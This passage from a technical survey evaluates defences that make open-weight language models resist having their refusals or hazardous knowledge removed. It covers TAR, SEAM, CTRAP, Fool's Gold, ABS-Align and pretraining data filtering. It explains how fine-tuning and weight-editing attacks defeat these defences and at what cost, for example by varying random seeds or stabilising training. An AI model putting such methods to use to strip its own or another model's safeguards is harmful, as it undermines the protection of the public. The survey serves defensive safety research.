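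The results for refusals were much weaker. After five attacks, each using 541 harmful conversations, an average of 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any tampering, the hardened model was easier to exploit, with 31.4% of attempts succeeding compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. Hardening also lowered its conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR is known for withholding knowledge, and these figures give little reason to think it makes refusals much harder to remove.

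People can still fine-tune a TAR model for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR withstands an attack, the model usually loses general ability too. The developers find this acceptable because they see keeping the model capable as the attacker's responsibility. The loss would also harm an innocent user whose training data happened to include some hazardous text.

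### SEAM and CTRAP: models that self-destruct

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that a capable model can quickly relearn whatever a developer selectively removes, because its general ability to learn is still intact. They prefer to make the model self-destruct, so that this general ability collapses when someone trains the model to be harmful.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM, which uses the coupling template. It relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and each training update moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise

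L_ul(θ) + α × L_up(θ) + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

The last term is the trap. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. An attacker's update of size η changes the general loss by approximately

−η × |g_a| × |g_b| × cos(g_a, g_b)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. As an invented example, suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01. If the cosine is 0, the attacker lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 and does no general damage. If it is −0.8, the same update also raises the general loss by 0.008, and the damage accumulates for as long as the gradients stay opposed.

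The trap makes an attack damage the model's general ability, but an attack that needed only a few updates would finish before the damage mattered. The loss term L_ul makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so that an attack needs more updates. A second term, L_up, trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, which also kept it stable. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model performed close to chance even before any attack. When they left out the trap, attacks hardly affected general ability.

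Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Wang and colleagues avoid this by moving the weights a tiny distance and measuring how the two gradients change. This estimate is inaccurate if the distance is too large, or so small that rounding errors dominate. In their tests, distances at either extreme damaged the model before the attack or weakened the trap.

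Researchers hardened Llama-2-7B using 4,000 harmful examples, refusals to the same requests, and 4,000 harmless examples. Its average score on four ability tests fell slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The hardened model learned new harmless tasks about as well as the original. It wrongly refused 16% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 24% for the original.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the hardened model by fine-tuning it with increasing intensity, usually on 1,000 harmful examples. Weak attacks left the model safe, and the strongest reduced its ability score to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier's harmfulness rating rose above 10% while ability stayed above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions, regardless of the amount of data or the fine-tuning method.

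By that standard, though, one attack in a separate test succeeded. In this test, the model was hardened against seven categories of harm and attacked with examples from the others. The gentlest attack produced a harmfulness rating of 11.7% and left the model's ability almost undamaged at 49.7%. The undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still helped, and stronger attacks did trigger the collapse. The margin is small, but it points to a weakness in the idea, because an attacker can train slowly and stop early instead of choosing settings that trigger the collapse.

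The more obvious countermeasure is to train on harmful and harmless examples together, so that the harmless ones repair the damage as it occurs. Wang and colleagues tried mixtures in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful. When a fifth were harmful, the hardened model's harmfulness rating was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original, and neither model lost any ability. They also tried a few other attacks adapted to the defence, but left for future research attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's ability.

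CTRAP aims at the same collapse by the look-ahead route. It works out the direction in which harmful training would push the weights, takes one simulated step that way, and trains the model so that after the step it would answer everything with the word "error". In symbols, it minimises

L_align(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × g_a)

where L_collapse is low when the model predicts "error" regardless of the conversation, and α is the size of the simulated step. On Gemma-2-9B, after fine-tuning on between 100 and 500 harmful examples, an average of 5.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 39.4% for a model with ordinary safety training. The protection weakened as the attack grew. Up to 300 examples the rate stayed below 3%, but it reached 7.2% with 400 and 11.3% with 500.

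Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service and can limit the amount and intensity of training, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it works against attackers who hold the weights.

### Fool's Gold: wrong answers after tampering

In 2026, Russinovich, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a defence that accepts that attackers can remove a model's refusals. Fool's Gold trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent, confident and wrong answers to hazardous requests once its refusals are removed. It focuses on attacks that edit the weights directly, without fine-tuning.

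Russinovich first strips the refusals from a copy of the model and collects its answers to hazardous requests. The copy then rewrites each answer to contain one critical error, such as a wrong quantity or a step out of order, with the rest left as it was. Training uses a version of the look-ahead template:

L_decoy(θ′) + L_refuse(θ) + 2 × L_KL(θ)

As before, θ′ denotes the weights after a simulated attack. L_decoy is low when the attacked model reproduces the flawed answers, and L_refuse is low when the released model still refuses. L_KL measures how far the released model's behaviour on harmless requests has moved from the original's. After 300 updates, further rounds of preference training use new answers sampled from the attacked model to train it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

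An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that models can be trained to behave differently after an attack. Russinovich trained one set of models to produce the phrase under a simulated attack and another set to produce it under normal conditions. After a real attack, the first set's use of the phrase rose from 0.55% of answers to 99.98%, while the second set's fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

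He tested eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to an automated judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. A human expert who checked a sample also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the gains.

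The defense relies on attackers being unable to tell which answers are wrong, and on wrong answers being expensive to act on. How well this works depends on the model. An attacker who drew 64 answers to each request and combined them got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B, but for 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure comes from only 24 requests.

Fine-tuning with outside information weakens the defence considerably. Russinovich trained the stripped Qwen3-14B on 100 unchecked answers from another company's model, which had also had its refusals removed. This cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for an undefended model. Training that rewarded only compliance left more than half the answers fatally flawed, because the reward ignored correctness. The defence therefore protects most when no other available model knows the answers, which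 would be true only for a frontier model.

The defense also does nothing against prompts that get past the untampered model's refusals. It works only for a model's first release, because an attacker who can get an undefended copy of the same model doesn't need the defended one.

The usual harmfulness scores largely don't capture the effect of Fool's Gold, because automated judges don't check whether an answer would work. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the defended model's harmfulness score after tampering was at most 0.18 below the undefended model's. By the definition of removal cost used so far, the defence achieves almost nothing, even though many of the defended model's answers would fail in practice.

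The defended model's wrong answers can still be harmful. The judge rated 6.9% of its outputs as potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download a modified copy without knowing its history could also receive confident but false answers. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and thinks that using them safely would require better control over the errors.

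### ABS-Align: spreading safety through the model

Another proposal of 2026 responds to the argument that safety training changes little of the model. Earlier work had found that refusals depend heavily on a small share of a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, so that an attacker can disable refusals by switching those units off. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to spread the behaviour more widely. Their method, ABS-Align, works like this:

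1. Compare the model's activations on closely matched harmful and harmless requests to find the neurons that matter most for safety.
2. Switch off the most important ones and train the model, using pairs of good and bad answers, until it refuses again without them.
3. Switch off the next group and continue, until all the neurons found in step 1 are off.
4. Switch them all back on, so that the model has both the old safety behaviour and the new.

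The defence was tested on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Against an attack that switches off safety neurons, it lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B from 0.81 to 0.11, and the scores of the other three models from 0.71–0.79 to 0.13–0.33. Tripling the attacker's budget raised the scores only to 0.25–0.39. The defence also helped against an attack it had not been trained for, which removes a single refusal direction from the activations. In that case, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.75 to 0.05.

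Part of the improvement came from more safety training. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training with no neurons switched off reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks, the most common way to remove refusals, so their results don't show whether ABS-Align resists them. The method could still make removal more expensive, because editing a model directly can be cheaper than training it. If ABS-Align blocks direct edits, an attacker has to pay for a fine-tuning run, which costs a few dollars for models of this size.

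### What hardening costs the developer

The developers report their costs in different units, but most of the costs look modest.

| Defence | Reported computing or data | Reported effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR (biosecurity) | 750 outer updates, each with a 64-update simulated attack, on eight high-end GPUs | General knowledge 67.3% → 54.7% |
| SEAM | About three times the training time of the same method without its trap | Average of four tests 51.6% → 50.8% |
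| CTRAP | 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training, with 6.7 GB of extra memory | Average accuracy on new harmless tasks within 1 point |
| Fool's Gold | About 30 hours for a model with 31 billion parameters | Mathematics score down by no more than 2 points |
| ABS-Align | 2,000 examples, with a second copy of the model in memory | General knowledge between 3.2 points lower and 0.7 higher |

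TAR requires the most compute of these methods. Its 750 simulated attacks total 48,000 updates, the same number as in 96 of the attacks used to test it. The developer runs this training only once, and even a hundred times the compute of a small attack is little compared with pretraining.

The loss of ability is harder to accept. TAR's biosecurity model lost 19% of its general knowledge score, nearly twice the relative loss that TamperBench allows an attacker. A developer can choose a milder setting. With a quarter of the weight on tamper resistance, general knowledge was 62.5% and hazardous knowledge after an attack was 39.9%. Compared with that, the full setting added 4.7 points of protection but lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points. Few companies would release a model that much weaker than they could have made it, especially if their competitors did not.

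Some of the smaller losses may also matter to particular users. Fool's Gold made the released version of the model gpt-oss-20b give specific wrong values in about 5% more of its answers about ordinary laboratory procedures, although its scores on general tests hardly changed.

None of these developers calculated a hardening gain. They mostly reported how a model performed against attacks of a fixed size, such as 500 updates for TAR or 500 harmful examples for CTRAP. Since even thousands of updates may cost only tens of dollars, a perfect score would show only that removal costs more than a sum almost any attacker could afford.

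## Independent retests of hardened models

The researchers who built TAR, SEAM and CTRAP chose the attacks for their own tests. Other researchers have since repeated attacks on hardened models, changed details of the attacks and run them for longer. In these retests, most of the published protection was weaker than it had looked and some disappeared, but a few results held up.

### Running the same attack five times

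Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the defences RepNoise and TAR. They used the developers' released hardened models, consulted both teams, and tried only the kind of attack each defence was designed to stop. In their simplest test, they reran the developers' attacks with the same code and data but let random factors vary between runs.

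Fine-tuning normally involves some random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed fixes them. RepNoise's developers had turned off the shuffling, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three training speeds they tested, the worst of the five runs left the hardened model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

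TAR gave a similar result. Before any attack, the biosecurity model scored about 25% on the test of hazardous knowledge, the same as guessing. Of the three attacks later repeated, the developers had reported that two failed completely and one brought the score back to about 45%. In the retest, each attack raised the score above 60% in the best of five runs, close to the ordinary model's score. The developers had reported their results accurately, and the published figures fell within the range of the five runs. But each figure came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

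An attacker can keep drawing. If one run succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average. Suppose the same attack always works on the unhardened model and every run costs the same. Then the hardening gain is

G = 1/p

If one run in five succeeds, G is 5 and a $10 attack costs $50. The attacker also has to find out which run worked, but asking each model a few questions is enough.

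*Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that its method, RepNoise, is very sensitive to the random seed and other training choices. With one seed, the hardened model withstood three passes through the harmful examples, but with another it failed after a single pass at the same learning rate. The paper's main results all use one standard seed. The appendix also describes a stronger attack with 10,000 examples that defeated the defence and left the model with a harmfulness score of 0.74.

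Testing with only one seed can also rank defences wrongly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes a rival defence, BECON, which had done worse than RepNoise under two attacks. BECON's developers reran both attacks with three seeds, and each time RepNoise scored better only with the first seed. Under one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores (out of 100, lower is better) were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. This is weak evidence that BECON is the better defence, because its developers had an interest in the outcome and reran only comparisons in which BECON had done worse. But the spread in RepNoise's scores matches what Qi and colleagues found.

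### Small changes, and what they revealed

Qi and colleagues then changed details that the developers had held fixed. When they replaced each team's custom training code with a widely used alternative, the attacks succeeded more often and more consistently. With a slightly different training schedule, a previously unreliable attack on TAR largely restored the hazardous knowledge every time.

The schedule mattered because TAR seems to depend on training becoming unstable. In the attacks that failed, training became unstable within the first few updates, which Qi and colleagues suspect damaged the model. When training stayed stable, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero. TAR's developers had presented a persistently high loss as a sign of resistance. A high loss can mean that the model is unable to learn the material, but it can also mean that the particular run broke down, which an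 attacker can avoid by training more carefully.

The retests also cast doubt on whether these methods remove harmful information, since training on unrelated text shouldn't restore information that is gone. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful requests. Training the TAR model on biology text covering knowledge its developers had wanted it to keep recovered most of its hazardous knowledge.

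This weakens one of the few possible obstacles to tampering, the scarcity of correct dangerous examples. If the information is still in the weights, ordinary text can be enough to recover it.

One weakness of the first TAR model appeared without any tampering. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The second version closed this gap but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused, and it lost ability on a wider range of tasks than the developers had tested.

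### From thousands of steps to several hundred

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims with outside tests across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. Methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

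The drop is probably smaller than it sounds, because the claims are measured in examples and the retests in steps, and each step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps would use 2,400 examples.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, based on 28 attacks. Twenty of those attacks were variations on one approach that used the same dataset, so the count overstated how varied the testing was. The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps. That is still an improvement on ordinary safeguards, which a few dozen steps can undo, but it adds little to the attacker's costs.

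### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps attacking. They used Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested six hardening methods: Vaccine, CTRAP, SDD, VAA, SAM-unlearning and Booster. VAA and SAM-unlearning resemble Vaccine, while Booster simulates an attack during training, as CTRAP does.

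Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used a simple attack. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples from a public dataset, for a total of 3,375 updates. They tested six hardening methods on four models at three learning rates, which determine how far each update moves the weights. This took 72 runs, plus 12 on the unhardened models for comparison. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run, spaced more closely at the start, and at each one they measured the harmfulness score on 1,000 requests that the attack had not used and general ability on 600 questions from four tests.

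Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. Individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some were too small to help an attacker much.

The clearest negative result was for Llama-3.1, where the defences made almost no difference at the highest learning rate. The six hardened versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unhardened model.

Other combinations ended differently. The table shows four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

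| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at end | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at end | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, 0.241 at end | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model much more harmful and also raised its general ability, perhaps because the defence had lowered it.

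CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse, but Zephyr lost only 13% of its general ability and ended up about as harmful as the attacked Llama-3.1 models. This run would narrowly fail the 10% capability constraint.

VAA was more effective against the attack on Qwen3. The model lost 44% of its ability, and its harmfulness peaked and then fell. An attacker could stop near the peak, but ability fell as harmfulness rose at every learning rate, so even the best compromise between the two might be a poor model.

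Zephyr hardened with VAA is the only case in which a defence withstood the attack. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at every checkpoint and at all three learning rates. However, hardening had lowered the model's ability score by 36% before any attack, from 0.664 to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether it would withstand a longer attack. VAA gave no such protection on Llama-3.1, so its success on Zephyr may depend on something particular to that model.

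Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay harmful fine-tuning but do not prevent it. Their results don't establish how long the delay is. In most of the hardened models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the unhardened models, which suggests that many of the delays were short. The checkpoints aren't enough to determine the length of the delay, because the training schedule was set for the full run. An attack with a schedule set for a shorter run might have done more damage with the same number of updates.

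The study has other limits. Each run used a single seed, which is a weakness given what happened when Qi and colleagues varied the seed. The results also depend on how well the team rebuilt each defence. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and the team adapted it to protect refusals, so its failure here is little evidence of how well it serves its original purpose. The study may also understate what an attacker can do, because its attacker used one dataset and didn't try to exploit the weaknesses of any particular defence. A more determined attacker could have mixed in harmless examples to preserve the model's ability. The six methods tested don't include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise.

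### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to search for the most damaging attack settings, instead of lengthening the attack. They tested the five hardened Llama models that developers had released. They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers.

Four of the rebuilt defences made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the score for the unhardened model. One of the four, Booster, had looked effective when Hossain and colleagues checked their version of it with a single fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B. The harmfulness score was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it. The models were different, but the contrast suggests that how effective a defence appears can depend heavily on which attack is used to test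 it.

Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, severely reduced the Llama models' abilities without protecting them. Scores on the MMLU-Pro ability test fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly worse than guessing, and average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data did just as much damage, so the data or training settings probably caused the loss of ability under CTRL, rather than its central idea.

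TAR did best, though not by much. The rebuilt version lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's developers released resisted attacks better. Its worst harmfulness score under any attack was 0.12 lower than the unhardened model's, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of requests, while the unhardened model refused 10%. When Hossain and colleagues used a second automated judge, the released model averaged 0.41 and the unhardened one 0.76.

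These are real signs of resistance, but the released model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened model. Part of the gap came from formatting, because 22% of the released model's responses gave no answer letter, although the question asked for one. A more lenient grader raised its score to 0.24, still far below the unhardened model's.

A loss of that size changes what the harmfulness scores mean. Hossain and colleagues measure the 10% limit from each model's starting point, so an attack on TAR could count as successful if it left the model with a score of about 0.16. Nobody seeking dangerous help would choose that model over the ordinary Llama, which anyone can download, and few legitimate users would either.

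Low ability doesn't explain all of TAR's resistance, since models hardened with CTRL and T-Vaccine lost even more ability and still complied. But the two models with the most promising results in these retests, the released TAR model and Zephyr with VAA, had both lost more than a third of their measured ability before the attack.

### Where hardening helped

The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues designed an attack with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful training examples, then searched for the Booster and TAR settings that best resisted it. Tuning Booster this way lowered the harmfulness score after the attack for two models that had both scored 0.56. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.07, but the base version of Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. Tuning TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B.

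Tuning also made the defences less damaging in five of six cases. Booster's standard settings lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points. The tuned settings lowered it by 8, which is still considerable from a starting score of about 45.

None of this tuning helped against full-strength fine-tuning. Every configuration of both defences ended with a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

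The weak attack reasonably represents some real situations. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit the number of updates and screen the training data, so that only a few harmful examples get through. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work may include some harmful text by accident. One of the released models, CRL, gave modest protection in such cases. After fine-tuning on harmless book passages, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unhardened model, but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks.

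An attacker who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits and can also try methods other than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both warn that defences against fine-tuning may not cover cheaper forms of tampering. If so, even perfect resistance to fine-tuning would raise the removal cost only to that of the next cheapest method.

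### How much a delay is worth

In the retests, hardening often delayed attacks and sometimes disrupted them, meaning that the attack damaged the model it was meant to exploit. Hardening prevented an attack once, within a limited budget, and left the model much weaker. Disruption may be easier to overcome than these results suggest, because the attackers in the continued-training study trained only on harmful examples and did not try to preserve the model's ability.

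Delaying an attacker is a reasonable goal in other kinds of security. Qi and colleagues cite ratings for residential safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful because a burglar has limited time before someone notices. Nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so a delay protects only to the extent that overcoming it requires money, skill or patience.

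Breaking a hardened model has so far cost little money. If stripping the refusals from an ordinary model takes 20 cents of computing and hardening multiplies that cost by 100, the attacker pays $20. Hardening would have to multiply the cost by 50,000 to raise it to $10,000. In the continued-training study, where a model became harmful and stayed capable, as Llama-2 did with Vaccine, the cost of the run is an upper limit on what an attacker has to spend. At the rates that Casper and colleagues give, 3,375 updates would cost tens of dollars, and the examples were free.

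The methods that outsiders have tested most thoroughly raised the attacker's costs by an amount that almost anyone could afford, and they often made the developer's model noticeably worse. The retests don't rule out a much larger gain from a better method, and none of these fine-tuning retests covered SEAM, Fool's Gold or ABS-Align.

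## Changing what the model learns in pretraining

All the hardened models discussed so far had learned the dangerous material before anyone tried to protect them. A model that never learned it is the most likely exception to the rule that alignment is easy to break, because removing its refusals doesn't give an attacker the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this approach.

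### Training without the dangerous documents

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with extra science. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed beforehand. The researchers wanted to keep the models from learning information that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they measured this knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP.

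The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on worrying topics. It flags any document that contains at least two of them. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak version does the same in the first stage, but in the second it passes flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them, so only 4.96% were deleted. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

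Filtering added at most 0.83% to the arithmetic operations used in training, but its share of machine time may have been higher. One filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours if they were busy throughout, while training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours. Many of those GPUs may have been idle, though, because checking text against the word list uses ordinary processors. A developer can also reuse the filtered text for later models.

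| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filtered models scored about that when they had to judge each answer separately. They did better when they could compare the options, possibly because some questions contain clues to the answer. However, O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

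General ability hardly changed. But these models are weak and answered fewer than half of the general knowledge questions correctly, so a loss that would matter in a leading model might not show up here.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on research papers about dangerous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They describe the filtered models as substantially resistant throughout. Filtering outperformed two baseline safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. Both baselines were based on circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

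None of these models had been through refusal training, so a comparison with refusals requires results from other experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most refusals with 51 examples. If those examples totaled 30,000 tokens, the attack on the filtered models used about 10,000 times as much text.

The difference is much less impressive in dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full run of the attack takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs $50. They interpret their results as showing that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. Filtering was therefore far more expensive to undo than refusals, but almost anyone with the right text to train on could still afford it.

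O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" and think data may be the real obstacle. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and suggest that good training data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate is loose because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the papers used in the attack came from a public archive. Truly dangerous instructions would be harder to find than these papers, but nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

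Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the removed data are public. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and left out proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47–79 and, by the usual estimate of training compute, took less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining. The compute needed for fine-tuning rose with model size, from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 650 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

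Rosati and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned its strongly filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions, with a short budget of 293 updates. Before fine-tuning, they changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same but made it learn faster. The changed model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered one. A change in the opposite direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the ordinary filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

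The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On questions held back from the training, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so some of the gap may have survived, although the results varied a good deal between runs. An attacker might also be able to make the unfiltered model learn faster, and learning the answers to particular questions is easier than learning a subject from papers. Still, the result seriously weakens the case for quoting 10,000 steps as the strength of the safeguard, since a change that takes almost no effort can shift the number.

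### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

A developer who has already trained a model can instead use unlearning, which trains the model further to remove its knowledge of a subject while keeping everything else. TAR, circuit breaking and RMU all work this way. RMU, the method researchers most often use for comparison, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

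Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much as a model trained with their best filter, even though it started out much worse. A low score at release is therefore a poor guide to how much training it takes to restore the capability.

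One explanation for why relearning is so quick comes from 2023 research, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. Further training only has to remove the wrapper. Knowledge of neighbouring subjects also helps, but a model pretrained on filtered data has that too.

Relearning speed also depends on how strongly a model's answers respond to changes in its weights. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues made a small model unlearn a classification task, and it took 280 steps to relearn. After they changed its weights in a way that left its answers the same, it took 25. Oddly, without this change, unlearned models took about 250 steps on average, longer than the 75 or so that models needed if they had never learned the task.

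Rathi and Radford's best filter hides individual words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents, because a web page about something else may contain a few sentences of medicine. They express its effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute that makes an unfiltered model equally good at medicine

For the largest model this was about 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The 7,000 reflects how little medicine the model learned from the filtered text, not how hard the filtering is to undo, because an attacker would train on medical text directly. When the researchers did that, undoing whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing word hiding took 13 times as many.

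Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go a step further and make the model unlearn while it is still learning. They filter the documents that look most medical, which make up 20% of the text, and keep some of them as negative examples. In its simplest form, an ordinary training step moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the prediction error L on permitted text:

θ ← θ − η × ∇L(permitted)

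After every 50 such steps, one step goes the other way on medical text:

θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(medical)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error, η is the step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then had to be trained on to predict such text as well as a model trained without any filter.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
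|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, followed by unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Hiding words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At a billion parameters, suppression required 20 times as much work from an attacker as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression did little harm to general ability, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology, as expected for a subject so close to the suppressed one.

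A hardening gain of 20 is better than most methods have achieved in independent tests, but the protection is tiny in absolute terms, because one high-end GPU can train a model this small on two million tokens in less than a minute. The measure probably understates the protection, since a model can get better at predicting medical prose before it knows much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the model trained on filtered documents for as long as Glarou and Jaggi kept training, though by the end it was level with the model trained on hidden words. They have not tried the method on a large model or with dangerous material, and no other researchers have published an attack on it yet.

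### What ignorance does not prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on a paper's abstract. Their filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search engine could find the abstract too.

Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied text, so it and filtering cover different weaknesses. Models with both safeguards also resisted prompts with worked examples and interference with their internal activations better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on most other tests. But no safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

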